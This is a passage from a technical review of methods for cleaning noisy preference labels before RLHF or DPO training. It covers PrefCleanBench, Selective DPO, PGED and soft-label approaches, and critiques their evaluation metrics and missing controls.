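IFD is the perplexity of a response when the model has seen the prompt, divided by its perplexity when it hasn't. A value above 1 means the prompt does not help predict the response. One filter removes pairs whose chosen response has a value above 1, then removes a share of those with the lowest values, because they are supposedly too easy to teach the model anything. The other two subtract the rejected response's IFD from the chosen one's and remove or flip the pairs with the smallest difference. Taken literally, these are the pairs in which the prompt helps predict the chosen response much more than the rejected one, which does not suggest that the label is wrong.

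Judging the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF with GPT-4o cost about $350. On four H200 GPUs, the committee method took under six hours and the reward-gap method took under sixteen.

### Training on both versions of the data

To test a method, Yeh and Li trained one model on the original dataset and another on the cleaned one. In the main experiments, they first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO, making one pass over the data in each stage.

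Both stages used the cleaned data, so flipping a label reversed the preference for DPO and also gave the model the formerly rejected response to imitate. The results can't separate these two effects.

The researchers measured the trained models in two ways. The first was the average reward that a gold reward model, which was not on the committee, gave their answers to test prompts. The second was the win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scored the answer from the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as the other model's answer.

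The table shows average rewards. The datasets other than HH-RLHF are UltraFeedback, labeled by GPT-4; PKU-SafeRLHF, which has harmful prompts and was labeled by people and AI models; and HelpSteer2, labeled by people.

| Method | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o | remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
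| GPT-4o | flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap | remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap | flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Committee, unanimous | remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Committee, unanimous | flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Committee, majority | remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee, majority | flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
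| Most tags | remove | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Varied tags | remove | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| IFD | remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| IFD difference | remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| IFD difference | flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee disputed gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. The gain was large on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and small on the other two. But across all thirteen methods, 30 of the 52 results were lower than with no cleaning. On UltraFeedback, only three methods gave a higher reward than the original data, one of them by 0.005.

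### Why removal did better than flipping

For five ways of choosing pairs, the benchmark tests both removal and flipping, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the pairs that the majority disputed gave an average reward of 8.478 and flipping them gave 3.179.

Yeh and Li explain this by noting that a pair can have problems other than a wrong label. If both responses give harmful advice, reversing the label still teaches the model to prefer harmful advice. They also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Responses to such prompts tend to be generic or made up, and so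 not worth imitating. Some of the flagged pairs had correct labels, so flipping those labels added errors.

The unanimous rule also tests this explanation. If 25% of labels were wrong and the six models were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, more than 99% of the labels that all six dispute would be wrong, and flipping them should help. But flipping them raised the average reward on HH-RLHF and lowered it on the other three datasets. So either the six models share many errors, or a wrong label isn't the main problem with these pairs.

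But this explanation can't account for another result of the same rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models disputed cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, about as much as flipping them did. Removing every pair that a majority (four or more) disputed, including the unanimous ones, raised it to 8.478.

Removing only the most suspicious pairs halves the reward, while removing them along with some less suspicious ones raises it by a third. The reason is unclear. The pairs with four or five votes may do great harm once the most suspicious ones are gone, or the training run may have failed for a reason unrelated to cleaning. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, so the variation in average reward between runs is unknown. If it can be as large as three points, the contrast between removal and flipping on this dataset means very little.

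### Does a committee discard more bad pairs than GPT-4o?

Removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed worked less well than the committee's majority vote on every dataset. To find out why, Yeh and Li looked at 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed. Most had responses of similar quality. They argue that when both responses were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and so kept the pair about half the time, while the committee's votes were mixed and the committee was more likely to remove the pair.

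The voting rule works the other way. If six models vote at random and independently, at least four of them vote against the label with probability

$$\frac{15+6+1}{64}=34\%$$

A single judge that guesses removes the pair 50% of the time. Correlated votes can raise the committee's removal rate, but not above 50%, because a three-three split always keeps the pair. Mixed votes therefore make removal less likely. GPT-4o may also remove fewer than half of such pairs, since it can give both responses the same score.

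The committee could still remove more harmful pairs if its votes were not random. For example, reward models may apply a different standard from the annotators, consistently scoring the less harmful of two bad responses higher where annotators preferred the more helpful one.

### What the win-tie rate measures

Majority removal also had good win-tie rates, from 65.0% on UltraFeedback to 77.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It ranked first only on HelpSteer2, with 75.0%. On HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter that keeps the prompts with the most tags did slightly better, at 76.0% and 78.0%.

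These percentages look more impressive than they are because ties count as successes. If the two models are equally good and tie on a share t of the prompts, the win-tie rate is

$$\frac{1-t}{2}+t=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{t}{2}$$

If 30% of prompts were ties, a model no better than its opponent would have a win-tie rate of 65%. The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o gave a tie, but the UltraFeedback results suggest that ties were fairly common. All thirteen methods have win-tie rates of at least 58% on that dataset, averaging 64%, although ten of them have a lower average reward than the uncleaned data. Majority removal's 65.0% on UltraFeedback is therefore not evidence of an improvement.

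The sample is also only 200 prompts, which gives a sampling error of around six or seven points either way. Most of the differences between methods with similar rates could therefore be due to chance.

GPT-4o supplies the win-tie scores with the same prompt it used for cleaning, but the results show little sign that this favours models trained on the data it cleaned. Removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed produced win-tie rates of 49.0% on HH-RLHF and 47.0% on HelpSteer2, among the worst in the benchmark. The researchers also compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. They report a high Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, but don't give the number.

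The average reward avoids the problem with ties, but it depends on the choice of gold reward model. An appendix repeats the measurement with two other reward models, QRM and OffsetBias. Majority removal came first in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On UltraFeedback, QRM scored the model trained on the original data higher than any of the models trained on the thirteen cleaned versions. QRM is not a fully independent check, because the committee includes a larger reward model from the same developer with the same design.

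### Choosing the share to remove

The reward gap and IFD methods require choosing what share of pairs to remove or flip. Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and put the best result in the main table. Picking the best of four noisy win-tie rates adds roughly three points through sampling error alone. The committee and GPT-4o needed no such choice, so they did not get this advantage. The committee still beat the reward gap and IFD methods, which makes its win over them a little more convincing.

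The criterion for the best result was also inconsistent. For removal by reward gap, the main table shows the share of data removed that gave the highest win-tie rate on UltraFeedback. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it shows 20% removal, which gave the highest average reward, even though 40% removal gave a higher win-tie rate (70.5% against 66.5%).

The researchers conclude that removing 20 to 30% works best and note that this matches earlier estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF. Their results hardly support that conclusion. They tested two removal methods on four datasets with two measures, which gives 16 best settings. Eight of these are 20% or 30%, the number expected from picking among the four shares at random. In four of the eight cases for average reward, removing only 10% gave the highest score.

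### The missing control

Removing data shortened training as well as changing the share of wrong labels, because every model made one pass over its data. A pass over HH-RLHF gives about 2,500 DPO updates, while 6,000 pairs give only 94.

The tag filters show how much this could matter. They don't use the labels or the responses, so they cannot directly detect a wrong label. On HH-RLHF, keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most tags discards more than 96% of the data, but the average reward rose from 6.001 to 6.720, a gain more than half as large as that from majority removal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same filter raised the average reward from 6.318 to 7.034.

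Complex prompts may be better training material. Or a shorter run of DPO may do less damage to a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. A control that removes the same number of pairs at random would separate the two explanations, but PrefCleanBench doesn't include one. The paper also doesn't report how many pairs the committee removed, so readers can't tell how much this shortened training.

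### Other base models and training algorithms

Yeh and Li repeated the majority-removal test with four more base models. The table shows how much majority removal changed the average reward compared with the original data.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
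| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

The best evidence in the benchmark is that all five models improved on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. On the other two datasets, the changes are small and go in both directions, so the claim that majority removal helps on all four datasets holds only for the base model in the main experiment.

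The two datasets with consistent gains are the ones with many harmful requests. This fits the researchers' account of pairs with two bad responses, and Fujisawa and colleagues found such pairs among those their own method removed from Anthropic's data. The committee may thus be useful mainly as a filter for harmful text, rather than as a way to find labels that an annotator got wrong.

With Llama-3-8B, the researchers also replaced DPO with seven other training algorithms. Counting DPO, majority removal increased the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Keeping the prompts with the most tags, a method that doesn't use the labels, increased it in 25 of 32.

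The worse of the two failures was on HelpSteer2 with CPO, where the average reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. GPT-4o's win-tie rate for the same model was 70.5%, which would normally count as a success, so at least one of these measures is misleading. The other failure was on PKU-SafeRLHF with KTO, where the average reward fell from 3.826 to 3.369 and the win-tie rate was 63.5%.

One success is just as strange. With an algorithm called ORPO, majority removal raised the average reward on UltraFeedback from 4.040 to 6.512, with a win-tie rate of 93.5%. No other model in the paper scores above 4.3 on that dataset. The result could be a reporting error or an unusual run, so it shouldn't count for much unless it is replicated.

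One of the seven algorithms, rDPO, corrects the loss instead of removing pairs. On the original data, it had a lower average reward than plain DPO on all four datasets. Majority removal improved rDPO every time, but even on the cleaned data it scored below plain DPO on the original data.

### Is it the number of judges?

Yeh and Li conclude that several judges work better than one because a group is less exposed to the biases of any single model. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of using several judges. GPT-4o is a general chat model that answers a prompt, whereas the committee consists of specialised reward models near the top of a leaderboard. The reward gap also uses several judges, since it averages eight models. The unanimous rule uses the same six models as the majority rule, but removing the pairs it flagged gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the four datasets.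 Cleaning the data with the best committee member alone would be the obvious test, but the benchmark does not include it.

A vote among judges can also be much worse than its best member. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested thirteen language models with at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where a judge has to find the best of four responses. Each model judged the responses in three ordinary ways: rating them one at a time, ranking all four together, and comparing them in pairs. In FLIP, the paper's own method, the model instead guesses the prompt from a response, and the response's score depends on how many words the guess shares with the real prompt.

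| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the output was usable |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one at a time | 17.3% | 26.6% |
| Ranking all four | 21.0% | 34.3% |
| Comparing in pairs | 19.7% | 32.9% |
| FLIP | 34.5% | 40.2% |
| Majority vote of the four methods | 20.4% | not reported |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The ordinary methods fall below that because ties and answers in the wrong format count as errors. Combining them with FLIP in a vote gave 20.4% accuracy, down from 34.5% for FLIP alone. The three weak methods outvoted FLIP, and they probably shared many errors because they relied on the same model.

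This experiment doesn't contradict the results from PrefCleanBench, because it combined four methods within a single model and nobody used the votes to clean data. But it shows that the quality of the voters matters more than their number. Specialised training makes a large difference even to very small models. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs, averages about 62% on the same four parts of the benchmark, though it was scored under slightly more lenient rules. The PrefCleanBench committee members had this kind of training, which may explain more of their success than the vote does.

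### Removing contradictions from a ranking

With more than two responses to a prompt, judges can contradict themselves, for example by preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a true ranking exists, we know that at least one of these judgements is wrong, even without a verified label.

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by having GPT-4o compare ten responses to the same question in pairs. Its judgements contained at least one cycle for 64% of the coding problems and 38% of the mathematics problems. These rates don't necessarily reflect many errors per problem, because ten responses require 45 comparisons and a single misplaced one can create a cycle. A judge who picked at random would avoid all cycles only about once in ten million attempts.

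PGED, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, merges the judgements of several evaluators and then removes contradictions. Each evaluator's judgements form a graph, with a node for every response and an arrow from the better response to the worse one. PGED adds the graphs together, so an arrow's weight is the number of votes behind it. It then looks for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle.

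Finding the best set takes too long for large graphs, so PGED uses a shortcut that builds a ranking step by step. It puts any response with no remaining wins at the bottom and any response with no remaining losses at the top. When neither kind exists, it gives the next place from the top to the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses. Finally, it deletes every arrow that contradicts this order.

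Suppose that three evaluators all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of the three prefer C to A. Deleting those two votes for C breaks the cycle with the fewest deletions. The final ranking is then A, B, C, even though a majority preferred C to A. PGED can therefore overrule a majority on one pair when the votes on other pairs outweigh it.

Hu and colleagues prove that this recovers the true ranking with high probability if every evaluator is right more than half the time and all errors are independent. The guarantee is weak for small groups of evaluators. With ten fully ranked responses and evaluators that are right 75% of the time, it ensures a 95% chance of success only with about 240 or more evaluators. The experiments used three or four, and real evaluators share errors. If all the evaluators consistently make the same mistake, it creates no cycle, so PGED would not remove it.

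The main experiment tested how well three small language models could pick the best of ten answers written by a much larger model. A program can check the answers on most of the five benchmarks, so those scores don't depend on another judge. PGED averaged 56.98, against 53.73 for majority voting and 54.87 for PGED without the removal of cycles. The 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers scored 53.07 when it picked among them itself, and 55.02 after the researchers removed the cycles from its judgements.

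PGED could improve on a majority vote only for datasets with three or more responses per prompt. An ordinary preference pair allows only one comparison, so removing the lighter of two opposing arrows is the same as taking a majority vote, weighted or unweighted.

Hu and colleagues included the kind of control that PrefCleanBench lacks, though for a different task. They generated eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, kept one per prompt and trained Llama-2-7B to imitate the kept responses. Across four sets of test questions, the model trained on PGED's choices had win rates 2.3 to 7.9 points higher than one trained on random choices. Training on the longest response to each prompt, which can be found without an evaluator, achieved 60% of PGED's average gain over random choice.

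## Flagged pairs that are difficult or contested rather than mislabelled

A model can disagree with a correct label because it can't solve the problem in the prompt or because the annotator's taste differs from the majority's. Most cleaning methods still treat a high loss, a negative margin or a vote against the label as a sign of error. Some earlier results suggest that flagged pairs aren't always mislabelled. Many of the pairs that PrefCleanBench's committee disputed had poor prompts, and CRM's "ambiguous" group included a pair of equally reasonable pizza recipes.

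### Three causes, one score

Here are three invented pairs. In the first, the user asks how many days a leap year has, and the annotator clicks "365" instead of "366" by mistake. In the second, the user asks whether 391 is prime. The chosen response says no, because 17 × 23 = 391, while the rejected one says yes, because 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it. In the third, the user asks what inflation is. The chosen response is two sentences long and the rejected one fills a page. Most people prefer the longer answer, but the annotator is among the 27% who prefer the shorter one.

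If a reward model gives each pair a margin of −1, the recorded label has a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31 in all three cases.

| Question | Margin | Loss | Careful people who would agree with the label | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in a leap year | −1 | 1.31 | almost none | flip the label |
| Is 391 prime? | −1 | 1.31 | almost all | keep the pair |
| What is inflation? | −1 | 1.31 | 27% | keep it as one vote among several |

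The model's prediction is correct for the leap year pair and wrong for the 391 pair. For the inflation pair, it matches people's preferences exactly, so better training could not lower the loss on that label. Judges' votes don't distinguish these cases either, since seven out of ten judges could vote against each label.

If the model is well calibrated, a margin as extreme as −5 means that fewer than 1% of people would agree with the label, so the label doesn't reflect the view of a substantial minority. But the question may still be a difficult one that the model answers wrongly with high confidence.

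Separating the three cases requires new information. A stronger model should give the 391 pair a positive margin and the leap-year pair a more negative one, while the inflation pair should stay near −1. Extra annotators would agree about the leap year and split on inflation, but they might also split on 391 if some don't do the multiplication.

Even unlimited votes on a single pair can't show whether people see a small difference clearly or judge a large one unreliably. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the score gap by a noise scale, as in the formula for the "stochastic" annotator, but let the scale differ between prompts. A gap of 1 with a scale of 1 then gives the same probability as a gap of 3 with a scale of 3.

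### Selective DPO: removing what a model finds difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that even correctly labelled pairs can harm a model if they are too difficult for it. They first measured difficulty by the "learned step", the training step after which a pair's DPO margin stays above 0.4. They recorded it for 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs in 40 training runs, ten for each of four models. The models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs, and the researchers take this as evidence that some pairs are inherently harder. But models would also be slow to fit a wrong label in every run, so a consistent order can't show whether a pair is difficult or mislabelled.

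Finding the learned step requires scoring every pair after every update. Selective DPO instead uses the validation loss, which takes less compute. It splits the dataset randomly in half, trains a DPO model on each half and uses each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. Three such splits give six models and three scores per pair. The average validation loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the average learned step. The method then trains on the half of the data with the lowest loss, in order from easy to difficult.

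Selective DPO is therefore a small-loss filter with cross-validation. It differs from the earlier filters mainly in the explanation given for why it works.

The researchers tested the filter on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult half of the pairs lowered the win rate, as judged by a reward model, by 9.4 points overall. Training on the easy half in shuffled order worked about as well as training on it in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from removing the difficult pairs. The researchers also tracked the win rate during ordinary training in random order. Halfway through, such a run approximates training on a random half of the data, a control that PrefCleanBench lacked.

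The table shows win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, with and without adjustment for length. "Flipped labels" means that the researchers used the reward model ArmoRM to identify wrong labels, then reversed them.

| Method | Mistral-7B, adjusted | Mistral-7B, unadjusted | Llama-3-8B, adjusted | Llama-3-8B, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO, flipped labels | 15.4 | 13.1 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
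| DPO, label smoothing | 15.2 | 12.7 | 17.7 | 14.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16 points over DPO uses unadjusted win rates. With the length adjustment, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and the researchers acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses. They took most of the baseline results from the SimPO paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They chose the 50% cut after seeing results on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The real advantage over a well-tuned DPO model is probably smaller than the table shows.

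### Are the difficult pairs mislabelled?

Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether label noise explains why performance drops when training reaches the most difficult pairs. They flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset known for its quality. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause.

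The test rules out only that most of these labels were wrong, because flipping a whole group adds errors whenever fewer than half of its labels are wrong. The researchers also ran the test on the cleaner of their two datasets. The difficult pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, and the researchers connect this to its known labelling errors.

Flipping only the labels that ArmoRM disputed is a fairer test, and it helped very little. But the test didn't include removing the disputed pairs, which PrefCleanBench found usually worked better than flipping them. A fair number of the labels could therefore still be wrong, even though flipping helped so little.

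The best evidence that some flagged pairs are difficult rather than mislabelled comes from varying the size of the model. With the Argilla pairs sorted from easy to difficult, the performance of Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters peaked after about 64%, 71% and 81% of the pairs, respectively. Since a larger model doesn't make a wrong label correct, the additional pairs that the largest model could use were probably mostly labelled correctly, and a filter based on the smallest model would have discarded them.

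Label errors may explain part of this pattern, because each model ranked the pairs by its own validation loss. A stronger model should be better at recognising correct answers to difficult questions, so the wrong labels would be more concentrated at the end of its ranking. It could then train on more data before reaching them. The percentages are also approximate, because the researchers estimated each peak by fitting a parabola to ten runs.

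### Should developers remove difficult pairs?

For someone training one small model, it may not matter much whether the flagged pairs are mislabelled or too difficult. If the last third of the ranked data makes the model worse, removing it helps either way. The distinction matters more for a dataset meant for many models, because the pairs worth removing may vary by model. Gao, Li and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse when trained with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own. Publishing the difficulty scores alongside the full dataset would let each developer choose a cutoff.

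Removing flagged pairs can also make a small model lose skills that the main benchmark doesn't measure. The researchers tested their models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO, easiest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4 | 43.7 |

The paper gives two reasons for Mistral's large drop. Many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics, and the trained model often gave the correct number in a conversational style that the test doesn't accept. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6. A developer who chose the cutoff by AlpacaEval win rate alone could easily miss this drop.

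### Why annotators disagree

A stronger model may eventually solve a difficult question, but it can't resolve a disagreement about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why annotators disagree. Its authors read 100 contested pairs from each of two datasets to develop a list of causes. Three authors then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement.

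Length was one common cause of disagreement. Annotators as a group tend to prefer longer responses, but individuals often want different amounts of detail. They also disagree about formatting, about answers suited to readers with different backgrounds or goals, and about requests where the choice is a matter of taste. Some annotators want the model to refuse where others want an answer, and when both responses refuse, they disagree about which refusal is better.

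A reward model that has learned the majority's taste in length or formatting will dispute even careful labels from people who wanted something else.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response might help identify close calls. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, each rated for strength from 1 to 3. They hid one annotator's judgement and kept the case if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They checked whether the hidden annotator preferred it too.

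| Average strength of the other judgements | Hidden judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 96.35% for weak judgements and 100% for strong ones. This 3.65-point difference was the largest possible, given the rate for weak judgements. All of the roughly 118 disagreements were in the weakest group. The researchers take this as support for using strength labels, but they caution that it doesn't make those labels calibrated probabilities.

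The near-perfect agreement in HelpSteer3 is suspicious. The counts are consistent with three annotators agreeing on 2,349 pairs and one dissenting on another 118, so any two annotators would agree about 97% of the time, compared with roughly 60% to 80% in earlier datasets. Many conflicting judgements may have been removed before the dataset was released.

Such a filter could have produced the result. If it had removed every pair with scores more than two points apart, a weak vote for response B (−1) could remain alongside a weak vote for A (+1), but not alongside a stronger one (+2). The filter would then guarantee 100% agreement with the stronger votes. A better test would use the unfiltered judgements.

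### Reliability weights that made no difference

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gave less weight to comparisons that seemed less reliable, but this did not usefully improve predictions with any of the more than ten signals it tested on six preference datasets. The signals included the annotator's English proficiency, signs of fatigue, and how often other judges agreed.

An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it can miss a real effect when there is too little data. Li instead used two equivalence tests. One starts by assuming an improvement at least as large as a chosen margin, and the other a deterioration at least that large. If the data contradict both assumptions, the effect must be smaller than the margin, which Li set at 0.005 in average log loss.

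This margin is less strict than it looks. If 80% of people agree with the label on every pair and a model predicts 76%, correcting the prediction would lower the average loss by only 0.0046, which would count as no difference. The measured effects were much smaller, at most 0.0002 on four datasets, with confidence intervals that ended at 0.0004 or below. In the same example, 0.0004 corresponds to an error of about one percentage point.

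For the other two datasets, UltraFeedback and the original Arena data, the results table lists only that weighting "hurts", with no effect size or test result. The text nevertheless reports equivalence on all six datasets, when the evidence supports equivalence on four and a loss of unspecified size on two.

Li did not train any language models, so the null result doesn't show that weighting is useless in training. The tests appear to concern rankings of existing models. In the original Arena data, 40,000 votes cover 63 models, or about 1,270 comparisons per model, so random mistakes largely cancel out with or without weights. In a preference dataset, however, a response may appear only once. DPO also gives a wrong label extra influence when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

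The signals also differ, since most of Li's describe the circumstances of a comparison, whereas the margin depends on the two responses. Weighting pairs by an annotator's language skills or fatigue probably won't help much, but the tests don't show whether weighting by margin works.

The main part of the paper argues for keeping weak judges on a panel and calibrating the panel's combined vote on pairs with known answers. The idea is reasonable, since even judges who are usually wrong are useful once their votes are reversed, as in Crowd-BT. But the results are hard to believe. On one benchmark, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%, although it only rescales the share of votes. This could happen if the correct answer had the same code in every pair, because the calibration could then learn to always predict that code.

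### Keeping disagreement as information

Developers who have several labels per pair can use a soft label instead of reducing them to one, with the share of annotators who prefer response A as the target in cDPO's smoothing formula. If three of four annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10 in A's favour, whereas a single majority label would push the margin up without limit. Training on all four votes as separate pairs has the same effect as the soft label, so preserving disagreement doesn't require a new algorithm.

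Four votes give only a rough estimate, though. Even if people are evenly divided, four annotators will be unanimous one time in eight. Soft labels also preserve mistakes. If 30% of annotators wrongly believe that 391 is prime, the model learns a 30% preference for the wrong answer. A majority vote would be better than a soft label for that pair, but not for the one about inflation.

*ResponseRank* uses agreement as a sign of how strong a preference is. It sorts a small group of pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to give them margins in the same order. For k pairs, the loss is

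$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{m_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{m_i}}$$

where m₁ is the margin of the strongest preference. The 1 in the denominator represents an artificial last item with a margin of zero, which pushes all the real margins above zero. With a single pair, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose annotators were unanimous on one pair and split three to one on another. If the model gives the unanimous pair a margin of 2 and the split pair a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.78. Swapping the margins raises it to 1.93. The split pair stays in the data, but the model learns a weaker preference from it.

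The method can also use response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some annotators are faster than others, so it compares times only within groups such as the judgements of one annotator. In simulations, it needed 61 to 83% of the data to match an ordinary reward model. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the information in them. But the method still treats every recorded preference as correct, so a wrong label from a very fast, careless click would have the strongest influence on the model.

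Khorasani and colleagues tried using preference strength more directly, by requiring a larger DPO margin for stronger preferences. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 50.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and an 8-billion-parameter one won 54.8%. Also adjusting for response length raised the larger model's win rate to 56.6%, and learning a noise scale for each prompt raised it to 65.3%. The learned scale seems to help, but these results come from one training seed. The researchers also warn that the scale may reflect unclear instructions or task difficulty as much as disagreement among annotators.

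### Majority filters and minority views

Majority-based filters can make divided opinion look unanimous. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B for a certain type of prompt. Keeping the majority label from three annotators raises A's expected share of the labels to 78%, and from five, to 84%. A reward-model filter can go further and remove every label for B, as in the confident-learning example.

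This may matter less for the final language model than it seems. DPO's margin is the change in the log-odds of A over B from the reference model, multiplied by β, often a small number such as 0.1. If the model learns the 70% preference exactly, its margin is 0.85, so with a β of 0.1 the odds of A over B grow by a factor of e^8.5, almost 5,000. A fully trained model would therefore nearly always write A rather than B, even without a filter.

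The more serious loss is information about when the minority's answer would be appropriate. For example, people who write short questions may prefer short answers, while most other people prefer long ones. A model trained on both sets of labels can learn to use the style of the question as a cue, but it can't learn this if a filter removes the labels that favour short answers. The same applies to annotators from a smaller language community or with particular views on refusals. None of the cleaning studies described so far reported results by annotator group, so the size of this loss is unknown.

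### Some flagged labels are plainly wrong

Keeping every disputed label because people's preferences differ would also be a mistake. Gao, Li and colleagues found two pairs they consider mislabelled among those with the highest validation loss in the Argilla data. In the first, the user only wanted punctuation added to a sentence. The rejected response did that, while the chosen one added a long description of the coast of North America. In the second, the prompt was a multiple-choice question. The rejected response was a plain "Yes", and the chosen one was a rambling, childlike answer that never picked an option.

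The model's disagreement with the label on the childlike answer was reasonable, because the label contradicted a pattern in the rest of the data. In the three pairs with the lowest loss, the rejected responses were in much the same style, full of giggling and bouncing.

By contrast, the examples from the middle of the ranking have correct labels. The researchers show a long addition, a logic question and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, all from around the point where performance began to decline. Three examples from each part of the ranking are very few, but they agree with the Fudan study, where GPT-4 rejected most of the labels on the pairs with the lowest margins and only about half of those on pairs with margins near zero.

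A small cut at the extreme end would therefore remove many clear errors and keep most of the difficult pairs. Selective DPO's 50% cut removes the addition problem along with the punctuation error. The AlpacaEval results suggest that the larger cut may still produce a better chatbot when the model is small, but that doesn't mean the discarded labels are wrong.

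## How cleaning methods are tested when the true preferences are unknown

A chatbot can improve even when most of the labels a cleaning method removes are correct, so the improvement doesn't prove that the method finds errors. Proving that directly would require the true preferences. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, for this reason, their benchmark can't measure how many bad pairs a method finds or how many good ones it flags by mistake. Researchers use four substitutes for a direct test, and each measures something different.

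| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flip some labels on purpose | how many of these flips a method finds | whether it finds the errors that annotators really make |
| Have people or a stronger model relabel a sample | how many flagged labels are wrong | errors that the relabellers share |
| Measure accuracy on held-out pairs with noisy labels | how well a model predicts annotators' choices | whether those choices are right |
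| Compare the language models trained afterwards | which model a particular judge prefers | why it prefers that model |

### How much damage flipped labels do

To show that a cleaning method repairs damage, a test needs noise that harms the trained model. Gao and colleagues measured how much label noise harms performance by treating an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. A smaller language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped them into four pairs. Simulated annotators labelled the pairs at a chosen error rate. After DPO training, the researchers used the reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. They repeated each experiment with five to ten random seeds.

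Gao and colleagues found that when the noise rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time, but with 50% wrong it did worse than the starting model.

This shape makes sense for random flips, because the signal in the labels is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes half.

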